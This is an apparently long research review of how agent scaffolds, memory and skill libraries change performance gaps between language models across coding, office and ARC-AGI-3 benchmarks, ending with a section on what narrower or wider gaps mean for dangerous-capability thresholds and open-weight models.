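These results conflict less than they seem to. A range of 27 points depends only on the extremes, so a single bad scaffold can produce it. A share of variance counts every score, and it also depends on which models a study includes. Starace's Level 2 scores show how much:

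1. Take the 15 averages in the Level 2 table and add up their squared distances from the overall average.
2. Do the same for the five model averages, multiplied by three because each covers three scores, and for the three scaffold averages, multiplied by five.
3. Divide each by the total. The remainder belongs to the interaction, along with chance.

The model accounts for about 75% of the variation, the scaffold for 13% and the interaction between them for 13%. Leaving out Haiku, a weak model, lowers the model's share to 24% and raises the scaffold's to 54%, making the scaffold the largest source of variation. Exgentic's percentages aren't directly comparable with these because together they leave about 71% of the variation to other sources, presumably including the tasks, interactions and chance.

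The choice of scaffolds matters in the same way. Claw-SWE-Bench adapted general-purpose agents to coding. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three established coding scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks, and reran each scaffold unchanged. Where they could put an upper limit on the difference between two scaffolds, that limit was 2 to 5 points, and swapping the scaffold changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. When every scaffold already works well, there is little room for a different one to improve results.

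A scaffold can have a small average effect and still greatly change the gap between models. In Liu and Han's study, the OpenCode scaffold trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. Its average advantage over those two models is less than 3 points, but using it changes the gap between them by more than 20. Exgentic's 0.6% is also an average, so we can't conclude from it that scaffolds leave the gaps unchanged.

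The experiments also differ in the type of task. *The Scaffolding Myth* points out that Exgentic puts agents into unfamiliar environments without any memory of earlier work. A scaffold that mainly stores lessons can't help there. The paper's evidence that memory helps on familiar tasks is a 12-point difference between ten tasks with good and bad retrieval, which is far too little to establish this. Still, the distinction is reasonable, and the courier results fit it, because an hour of deliveries gives an agent time to learn from its first mistakes.

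### Are weaker models more sensitive?

*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested seven scaffolds with ten models on realistic office work. No scaffold was best for all ten models, and GLM-5.3's rate of fully completed tasks varied by 13.5 points between scaffolds. The scaffold with the highest average score, which includes partial credit, did not always complete the most tasks, so a scaffold could narrow the gap between models in average score but widen it in completed tasks.

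*Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which tests five models in each of four scaffolds, cites Harness-Bench as evidence that weaker models are more sensitive to the scaffold. Starace found this pattern only at Level 1. On the long, multilingual tasks of *PolyWorkBench* (2026), the strongest models were among the most sensitive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex. The much smaller Qwen3.6-35B's scores ranged from 66.6% to 79.3%, and GLM-5.1's scores in the four scaffolds differed by less than one percentage point.

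The gap between Opus and Qwen depends heavily on the scaffold. Opus leads by 13 points in Claude Code. In Codex, Opus scored 69.8%, and Qwen's lowest score in any scaffold was 66.6%, so Opus leads there by at most 3.2 points and may be behind. This narrowing is unwelcome because the better model gets worse. Opus scored lowest in a competitor's scaffold, which also suggests that the fit between model and scaffold matters more than strength here.

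How much a model's score varies between scaffolds doesn't indicate whether scaffolding narrows or widens the gap. A weak model that varies by 25 points may be catching up with stronger models on one scaffold and falling further behind on another, as Haiku did.

### Crossing memory with everything else

Apart from AgentSpec, these experiments change the whole scaffold at once or only its planning structure, so they reveal little about memory. SkillBuffBench would test memory separately from the scaffold. Dong and colleagues plan to run 11 models in each of four scaffolds, with memory on and off. They would test each of these setups with no skills, with a skill chosen by a person, and with a library in which the agent has to find the right skill itself. That makes 264 combinations and, with four tasks and three repeats, 3,168 runs. They have published the design but no results so far.

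The memory holds records of tasks that the agent completed successfully. Because the scaffold stays the same when memory is switched on, the comparison would show which models gain from memory and whether they still gain under a different scaffold. It would also show whether an agent that remembers a past success still needs a skill. Each task specifies the tools that all four scaffolds may use, so that none wins merely because it comes with better tools.

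The design is better suited to comparing strong models than to showing how scaffolds affect weak ones. It uses the two most capable models from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and the best open model from each of five Chinese companies. It includes nothing comparable to Haiku or the small Qwen models, for which the scaffolds in the other studies made some of the largest differences.

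## Tests of transfer to other tasks and model families

A crossed experiment compares models and scaffolds on one set of tasks, and its result may not hold on another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, with a scaffold people had built for one ARC-AGI-3 game, scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Someone who saw only the first score would conclude that this scaffold could close almost any gap to a stronger model.

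The same doubt applies to a change of model, because notes that help one weak model may not help another.

### From coding problems to mathematics

If an agent practises on coding problems and then does better at mathematics, the stored problems may have helped, or the memory system may organise any material well. *Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* separates these explanations by varying the architecture (how the system stores and retrieves experiences) independently of the content (the experiences themselves). It uses programming problems from LiveCodeBench as the old domain and the MATH benchmark as the new one, and tests five memory systems, from simple retrieval to designs with several tiers. The agent can only read its memory in the static condition, while in the dynamic condition it also keeps learning.

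The effect of transferring the architecture varied by system. In the static condition, transferring the content added little compared with having no memory, which is unsurprising because a solved programming exercise rarely helps with a geometry problem.

The study used two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. The weaker model gained up to 15 percentage points and the stronger up to 7, so the study suggests that transplants help most when a model's own ability is limited.

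That is weak evidence of a narrower gap. The "up to" figures are each model's best result from many conditions, so chance inflates them. The two gains may also come from different memory systems. If the weaker model initially failed about twice as many problems, gains of 15 and 7 points would eliminate roughly the same share of each model's failures. And with only one small model from each of two families, any difference in how the families use notes would look like an effect of ability.

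### Between different kinds of coding

The order reverses when the change of task is smaller. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on six benchmarks, ranging from short programming exercises to machine-learning research. On each benchmark, the agent could retrieve three memories, all from the other five benchmarks. The scores are the average percentages of tasks solved at least once in three attempts.

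| Model | Without memory | With insights from other benchmarks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.2 | 56.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 | 56.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 48.3 | 50.1 | 1.8 |

Here the weakest model gained least, but the difference is small. The comparison also slightly favours GPT-5-mini, because Kim and colleagues tried four memory formats on that model and show only the winning format for the other two. It would be hard to argue from these figures that the gaps changed.

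The format of the memories had a clearer effect. Short general insights added 3.7 points for GPT-5-mini. Raw records of commands and their results contain many details that are wrong for the next task, and they added 1.1 points but lowered the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 31.5% to 27.0%.

The agents mostly carried over working habits, such as editing safely and testing a change before submitting it. The project page for *Memory Transfer Learning* attributes only 5.5% of the rescued tasks to an algorithm the agent had learned elsewhere.

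Even habits do not transfer to every task. For web agents, Auto-Dreamer discards the advice to check before submitting. Perhaps the advice works better in coding because an agent can run a test and get a definite answer, whereas a web agent that checks again may only reread the same page.

### New tasks of the same kind

Memory can fail to carry over even when the type of task stays the same. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested five methods in which an agent practises and a model rewrites the agent's skill after each round to fix the failures. They ran these methods, plus a skill written once and never revised, on six benchmarks. Every run used Qwen3-Coder-480B, and the test tasks stayed hidden until each method's skill was final.

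Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved the score on the practice tasks. On the test tasks, 5 of those 21 kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. With 10 of the 36, the agent scored lower than it did with no skill.

Two edits from one run show how this happens. In round 2, the model added general checks, such as verifying that all required files exist. The practice score rose by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. In round 9, it edited an instruction to require a summary file for every task instead of only when the task calls for one. The practice score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5.

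Some of the lost gain was bound to disappear, because choosing the 21 skills that did well in practice also selects for luck. Most of the test sets have 40 tasks or fewer, so one task can move a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points. But the rewritten rule about summary files is a real error, and a model that reads the skill can often spot such errors. When Piao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate finished skills, its ratings matched the test results in 108 of 126 pairs. It predicted the effects of single edits poorly, so developers still have to run those edits to test them.

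The experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether weak models lose more of their gains on new tasks. They easily could, because a weak model fails more practice tasks and so gives the rewriting step more failures to patch. A study that measured its models on the practice tasks might then report a narrower gap that would widen again on new tasks.

The same paper proposes keeping only a guide to writing skills. For each new task, the model reads the guide and the task's files, writes a fresh skill and discards it afterwards, so column names from one spreadsheet can't end up in the instructions for another. This method scored highest on all six benchmarks, 4.3 to 22.5 points above the best existing method. It also checked its output and could retry once, which the other methods could not, so the guide may not account for the whole gain.

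### Models that revise their own scaffolds

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, let models rewrite the whole scaffold. The experiment has four steps:

1. A model, working in a fixed coding scaffold, writes a program that calls the same model to play ARC-AGI-3 games.
2. The program plays five development games.
3. The model receives the records, scores and costs, and revises the program. It then repeats the cycle once.
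4. All three versions play twenty other games, whose results the model never sees.

Scores run from 0 to 100 and depend on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. The experiment covered seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, with three runs from scratch for each of these nine conditions.

Over the 27 attempts, two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 on the held-out games (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35). Fifteen attempts improved on the held-out games and twelve got worse. Because the interval includes zero, the revisions may have no average benefit on held-out games. There is stronger evidence that scores on the development games overstated the benefit, since the interval for the 5.62-point difference between the two gains runs from 1.78 to 9.77.

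The average combines large gains and large losses. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the held-out score from 29 to 54 with one revision that changed how the program budgeted its actions and managed its memory. In another attempt, the same model at a higher effort setting replaced a continuing conversation with separate calls and short notes. The cost per game fell from $31 to $7, and the score fell from 44 to 22.

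The table gives the held-out averages for each condition. (Astra's are calculated from the overall averages and the other models' scores.)

| Model and reasoning effort | First version | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 83 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 42 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 31 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 26 | 29 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 21 | 24 |
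| Claude Opus 5, high | 12 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0 | 0 |

Astra gained the most, although it had the least room to improve, while the three weakest models stayed near zero. Astra's lead over Terra grew from about 79 points to 94. One would expect this if building and revising a scaffold requires the same abilities as playing the games. The order in the middle of the table is much less certain, because each average comes from three attempts, and the scores from ten runs of one unchanged program had a standard deviation of 4 points.

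The models could have kept an earlier version but never did, and all 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Keeping whichever version scored best on the development games would have produced an average held-out gain of 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68). Lehmann and Vahdati devised this rule after seeing the held-out results, so it still needs a fresh test. They also cite RRSI, a method that limits the size of edits and applies stricter tests before accepting them. Its gains did carry over to new tasks after 20 to 40 rounds.

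### The same skills in different models

A change of model can undo a gain even when the tasks stay the same. In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote the same advice for household tasks at three levels of detail and gave it to four sizes of Qwen3 in ALFWorld. The 4B model did best with the moderate version, the 14B and 32B models with the detailed one, and the 8B model with no advice.

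In the records, the 8B model explored and deliberated more than it needed to when it had the skills in its prompt, whereas without them it often solved a task with a short, direct series of actions. This difference may explain the result.

Yu and colleagues then had a stronger model tailor the skills to each Qwen model by reading the failed attempts, rewriting the advice and searching for versions that scored better. The table shows success rates in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

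| Model | ALFWorld, no skills | ALFWorld, shared skills | ALFWorld, tailored skills | WebShop, no skills | WebShop, tailored skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1 | 20.0 | 31.4 | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1 | 25.0 | 57.9 | 4.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9 | 42.1 | 64.3 | 2.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4 | 41.4 | 65.7 | 6.6 | 34.6 |

With shared skills, the 8B model's lead over the 4B model on ALFWorld's household tasks shrinks from 15 points to 5, mostly because the 8B model gets worse. With tailored skills, the lead grows to 26.5 points. Testing only one set of skills would therefore give a misleading answer about whether skills narrow the gap.

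Tailoring also didn't favour the weakest model, the 4B, even though a stronger model had fitted the advice to its failures. In ALFWorld, the gains rose with size, from 14.3 points for the 4B model to 29.3 for the 32B model. The gap between those two grew from 19.3 points to 34.3, and from 1.0 to 1.4 in log-odds.

In WebShop, the smallest model starts far ahead of the others and finishes last. Skills therefore helped the weaker models most if "weaker" means a lower starting score, but helped the weakest model least if it means fewer parameters.

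A parallel test with Google's Gemma 3 models gave a similar result. Yu and colleagues report that models of equal size from the two families did best with different versions of the advice, but the two sets share only one exact size, 4B, so this comparison is narrow. It fits the GAIA results, where the benefit of a rater seemed to depend on the model's family.

### Moving a finished scaffold to another model

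Lehmann and Vahdati also exchanged some of the ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds between models. Terra and Luna still scored poorly with scaffolds that Sol had built, so their problem was at least partly in playing the games. Sol scored near zero with scaffolds that Sonnet had built, so Sonnet's problem was at least partly in the building. All three weak models had started with almost the same score, but a better scaffold could rescue at most one of them. (The study didn't test whether Sonnet can play well with Sol's scaffold.)

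In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had coding agents try to improve other agents' scaffolds in 105 runs. The best set-ups improved results by an average of about 8–9% on three benchmarks that reward good use of tools, but almost no run helped with graduate-level science questions or mathematics. Gains also varied by domain in SkillsBench, where mathematics had the smallest gain.

Ursekar and colleagues describe the generalisation of these improvements across models as fragile. They also found that the coding agents strongly preferred changing prompts to changing the structure of the program, which may partly explain the fragility. An instruction not to give up too early helps only models that tend to do so, while a new search tool adds a capability to any model that can call it correctly.

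Memory may transfer more easily if it records the state of the work rather than advice. *COMEM* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate, smaller model to summarise a long task while the main agent continues to work. The agent reads the latest summary along with its most recent steps in full. Training rewards the smaller model for summaries that lead the agent to act as it would with the whole history. On SWE-bench Verified, this made the system about 1.4 times as fast and preserved most of its performance.

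This separation lets developers improve the memory and the agent independently. A summary of which files have changed and which test still fails should be useful to almost any coding model. However, the reward depends on a particular agent's decisions, and a weaker agent might need details that the summary leaves out. Training also changes the memory model's weights, so CoMem changes more than the scaffold.

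### Which results can be generalised

Additions transfer best when they leave little for the next model to interpret and contain little that is true of only one task. A correct fact about an app, for example, needs little interpretation but is useless in another app, while a habit such as running the tests applies to most coding work. The best level of detail therefore depends on where the notes will be used. Requiring exact command names, as ExpHarness does, makes sense for an agent that will keep using the same apps but would be a poor rule for Kim and colleagues' mixed benchmarks.

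The finding that practice scores overstate gains is better supported than most, because it appears both with one model on six benchmarks and with seven models on ARC-AGI-3. A model that can't carry out the basic steps of a task will probably gain little from another model's scaffold, unless the scaffold takes over those steps. Neither finding is enough to predict how large a gain will be.

The size of a gain, the best format and the order in which models benefit are much less safe to generalize from one study to another. The transplant study and Kim and colleagues' study used different tasks and found that models benefit in opposite orders. Yu and colleagues also found opposite orders in their two environments, even though they tested the same four models in both.

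Parameter count is a particularly poor guide to that order. It doesn't indicate whether training taught a model to follow long instructions, call tools in the right format or abandon a plan that isn't working. Of the four sibling models, the shared household skills harmed only Qwen3-8B, which was neither the largest nor the smallest. Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, had the lowest starting score and the smallest gain in Kim and colleagues' table. Testing a model on the intended tasks with and without the notes gives much better evidence, as long as those tasks weren't used to write the notes.

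## Observations from leaderboards and deployed agents

Many of the experiments so far used small open models, or scaffolds that researchers wrote for a single paper. Public leaderboards and companies' own tests cover the current models and scaffolds that people use, and developers have tuned those scaffolds for months. If that tuning helps weak models more than strong ones, or the reverse, the difference should appear in these results.

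Leaderboard entries are hard to compare because they differ in several ways at once. Between two submissions, a company may have changed the model, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the token budget, and readers can't tell from the scores alone which change mattered. Golev (2026) points out in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that leaderboards usually rank coding agents by model name and often leave the scaffold vague.

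### What a single score contains

According to SWE-bench, entries on its Verified leaderboard range from simple agent loops to systems that make several attempts and review them, so a weak model with many attempts can finish above a stronger one with a single attempt. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* puts the gain from such combinations at 3–8% and credits most of the score to the quality of the model. By contrast, *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, argues that any one component of an agent can change a score by about as much as a new generation of model.

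Some organisations avoid the problem by running every model in the same plain scaffold. Vals AI gives each model only a command line, and SWE-bench has a similar "Bash Only" ranking. These rankings compare models more fairly, but they don't show whether a better scaffold would narrow or widen the gap, because they don't test the models in one. The plain scaffold can also change over time. Future AGI, a software vendor, notes that Scale AI's leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, now runs newer models in a different scaffold from older ones.

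### A 20-point range and a 4-point range

Guo and colleagues collected SWE-bench scores for models in different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored between 33.6% and 53.6%. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, from 2025, scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The Opus models' lowest score is about 40 points above Sonnet's lowest, and their highest is 24 points above Sonnet's highest. This suggests that stronger models need less scaffolding, and that good scaffolds narrow the gap.

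These ranges do not isolate the effect of the scaffold. Anthropic released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and the second range covers two versions of Opus, so part of each range may come from differences between the models. A range also tends to grow as people try more scaffolds.

Some of the contrast comes from the scale:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 |
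|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score | 33.6 and 53.6 | 73.2 and 77.6 |
| Difference in points | 20.0 | 4.4 |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Share of failures removed | 30% | 16% |
| Share removed, if 82 tasks are impossible | 40% | 42% |

The last row allows for faults in the benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best scaffold would have removed the same share of failures on the other tasks for both generations of model.

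That limit is probably too strict, because a model can sometimes guess what a faulty test requires, and the audit found that frontier models had seen some of the tasks in training. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks had errors. If 10% had errors, the shares would be 35% and 26%.

SWE-bench Pro is harder, so it is a better test of whether the ceiling explains the small range. Future AGI reports that Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on it in a scaffold called SWE-agent and between 49.8% and 51.8% in three commercial products. The range is only 6 points, even though the model failed about half the tasks and had plenty of room to improve. In log-odds the range is 0.24, the same as on SWE-bench Verified. Something other than the ceiling must have made the range smaller than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, although different organisations ran these tests and four scaffolds are a small sample.

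One possible explanation is that the scaffolds improved. In 2024 developers were still working out how a model should open, search and edit files. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with first showing that a redesigned interface could substantially raise the score of an unchanged model. Once other developers copied the ideas that worked, the bad scaffolds disappeared, and the range would have shrunk for weak models too. This explanation fits Liu and Han's finding that three established coding scaffolds gave similar results.

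Training may also explain why newer models depend less on their scaffolds. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train models in interactive environments, which builds planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the weights. A model trained this way needs less help from its scaffold, but developers can train small new models this way as well as large ones. Opus 4.5 is both newer and stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the SWE-bench scores can't show whether newer training or greater capability reduced its dependence on the scaffold. To separate the two, someone would have to test the old model in today's scaffolds and the new one in those of 2024, or compare weak and strong models released around the same time.

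### Thirteen current models on Ramp's coding tasks

In November 2026, the blogger micjm published a comparison of the second kind, *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*. It used results from Ramp, a business software company that had tested models on coding tasks in their vendors' own ("native") scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. The post compared how much performance each model lost in the generic scaffold with its score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. These are the three largest and three smallest losses.

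| Model | Index | Native scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |

Across 13 models, those with a higher index tended to lose less. The index accounts for 30% of the variation in the losses (R² = 0.304, p = 0.051), but the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from about zero to 0.85. micjm also noticed the pattern in Ramp's chart before testing it on the same data, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the pattern, because the ranking came from a separate set of tests.

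The vendor may matter more than the strength of the model. Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. Two of the three models with the largest losses are OpenAI's, while the two strongest models in the table, both from Anthropic, lost little without their native scaffold. A large loss could mean that the model is weak, that its vendor makes an excellent scaffold, or that the vendor trained the model to work in that scaffold.

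Comparing models from the same vendor removes much of this confusion. Terra's index is twice Luna's, yet both lost 9.8 points, so Terra leads by 18 points in either scaffold. Fable leads Opus by 1.8 points in the generic scaffold and 5.6 in the native one. Native scaffolds don't narrow the gap in either pair. They do narrow the gap between Luna and Fable, from 30 points to 21, but those two models come from different vendors. Opus leads Terra by 10.6 points in the generic scaffold but trails it by 2.6 when each model runs in its native one.

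These pairs come from the extremes of Ramp's results, so they are more useful as counterexamples than as estimates of a typical effect.

### METR's scaffolds against commercial products

Some independent evidence suggests that strong models perform about as well without their native scaffolds. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR normally uses two general scaffolds, a ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate them.

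METR (2026) tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and neither time horizon differed significantly from the earlier result with ReAct or Triframe. Sceptics had suggested that those two scaffolds understate what models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex. When METR resampled the tasks, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

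METR checked whether token limits had lowered the products' results. It raised the limit for Opus in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. It also inspected tasks on which the products had done much worse and corrected some scoring errors.

The transcripts suggest that products for interactive work can be a poor fit for tasks without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to save its changes, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, found only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

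Each product faced a demanding comparison, because it was tested against the general scaffold that seemed to suit its model better. Preliminary tests suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier tests with Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But all of these models were strong for their time, so the results don't rule out a benefit for weaker ones.

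*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports a similar result for newer models on 80 private coding tasks. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in a neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in the neutral one. Both models failed about half the tasks, so a ceiling effect can't have hidden a large benefit from the native scaffolds. However, the intervals are wide enough to allow a benefit of about 7 points for either model. The effect on Opus also varied by type of task. It did 9 points worse in Anthropic's scaffold than in the neutral one on repairs to existing software, but almost 24 points better on programming contests, though Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data.

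### A strong and a weak model on one company's code

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, the data company Snowflake tests agents on 65 changes that its engineers had already made to its software. Opus 5 had about the same pass rate in four scaffolds, but the smaller Haiku 5.5 passed more often in Snowflake's experimental "REM mode" than in Claude Code. REM mode turns file, search and database operations into Python functions that the agent calls from a single tool.

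The gap between the two models is smaller in REM mode than in Claude Code because the weaker model improves. One would expect this if strong models can work with almost any reasonable set of tools. However, Opus 5 in REM mode solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts, so a better scaffold could add little on that measure. Snowflake also makes the scaffold that performed best.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

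A very strong model's score can still depend heavily on its scaffold. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 99.9% with a second scaffold, the Provider Adapter.

The scaffolds differ mainly in what the model can retain during a game. In the standard scaffold, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary.

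OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why this matters. The official scaffold discarded a model's reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, with less and less of its history.

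This kind of forgetting affects a coding agent less because it can reread the files and rerun the tests. In a game without instructions, whatever the agent has worked out about the rules exists only in its context. This may be why the scaffold made a difference of more than 35 points here and almost none in METR's tests.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
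|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the adapter adds 36 to 81 points. If the settings count as weaker and stronger versions of one model, the adapter shrinks the range of their scores from 45 points to 3. Scores with the adapter are close to the 100% maximum, however, so harder games might show larger differences.

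Oddly, in the standard scaffold Astra did twice as well with reasoning turned off as with low reasoning effort. Perhaps a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking in visible notes, which the scaffold keeps.

According to ARC Prize, Astra's notes used a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules and the next moves, and were more precise than other models' notes. Rankings in the standard scaffold therefore partly reflect how well models write their own memory notes. The adapter might help the models with the worst notes most, which would narrow the gap between models.

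In the nearest available comparison, however, the weaker model gained less. When OpenAI added retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. Sol gained 25 points, or 29% of its headroom, while Astra at maximum effort gained 36 points, or 96% of its headroom. The comparison is rough, because Astra played a different set of games and OpenAI used its own version of the scaffold. But in the standard scaffold Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the set Astra played (7.8%), so the difference in games probably favors Sol.

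ARC Prize's announcement gives adapter scores only for Astra. People still compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% without it, a difference of 92 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison and notes that TNW's own coverage had repeated it. When both models use the standard scaffold, the gap is 55 points.

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent toolkit, reports a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own scaffold, compared with 30.16% in the standard one. If that result holds on the games Astra played, the scaffold has let Opus 5 catch up with Astra, which had led it by more than 32 points. But the figure comes from the toolkit's maker, and a scaffold that works on familiar games can fail on new ones, as the one for Opus 4.6 did.

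ARC Prize says it will report results for both scaffolds on its leaderboard from now on. Once a weaker model has a score with each, readers can calculate whether the adapter narrows that model's gap to Astra.

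## What narrower or wider gaps would mean for safety

A scaffold can make dangerous abilities more common without changing the gap between any two models. Suppose an AI system can do serious harm once it scores 70 on some test, and memory adds 10 points to every model's score. A model that scored 65 now scores 75 and can do serious harm, although the gaps between models are unchanged.

For safety, how far weaker models trail stronger ones is a separate question from whether any model has reached a dangerous level of capability. These invented scores show how the answer to one can change without changing the answer to the other.

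| | Weak model | Middle model | Strong model | Strong model's lead over weak | Models at 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 30 | 50 | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Memory helps all equally | 40 | 60 | 75 | 35 | 1 |
| Memory narrows the gap | 55 | 71 | 73 | 18 | 2 |
| Memory widens the gap | 32 | 58 | 90 | 58 | 1 |

When memory narrows the gap, two models pass a capability threshold but neither goes far beyond it, which is worse if the danger lies in many people having the capability. When memory widens the gap, only one model passes the threshold but it goes much further, which is worse if the danger lies in what the most capable system can do.

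### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a similar pair of outcomes for the falling cost of training. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. By 2021 it cost $5. They write performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on training compute and f improves over time as chips and algorithms get better. Each improvement in f does two things:

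- It lowers the spending needed for a given level of performance, so more developers can reach that level. This is the access effect.
- It raises the performance that a given amount of spending buys, so the developers who were already ahead can go further. This is the performance effect.

To apply this to memory, let i be the bare model's capability and f its score with memory. The access effect is that a weaker model can reach a given score, and the performance effect is that the strongest model can exceed its previous best. Both occur whenever memory helps every model, even if the gap stays the same.

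In Pilz and colleagues' model, the biggest spenders keep their lead, so they encounter dangerous capabilities before other developers do. This delay gives governments and companies time to prepare. For example, defenders could use a leading model to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may still have a large advantage.

A stronger model's lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the best ones almost no room to improve. A harmful task with a definite end point has a similar ceiling. Once a weaker model can complete the task, people no longer need the stronger model to do it.

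Memory differs from training compute in two ways. In Pilz and colleagues' model, a better f never lowers performance, but memory made several language models in the experiments perform worse. Each developer also has to pay for its own training run, while a good set of notes costs almost nothing to copy.

### How far open-weight models trail

The access effect matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, but developers of open-weight models permanently lose these options on release.

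In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better than it. The average lag is six months if the open-weight model's estimated score must be strictly higher than the earlier leader's. The average gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

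The index has no term for the scaffold. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α determines how sharply the benchmark separates models. This is a log-odds scale, so a scaffold that multiplied every model's odds of success by the same factor would leave the gaps in the index unchanged. If a scaffold helps only one model, the formula counts the benefit as capability. On the ARC-AGI benchmark, a rise from 48% to 72% corresponds to 5 ECI points, although the effect on the overall index would be smaller because it draws on other benchmarks too.

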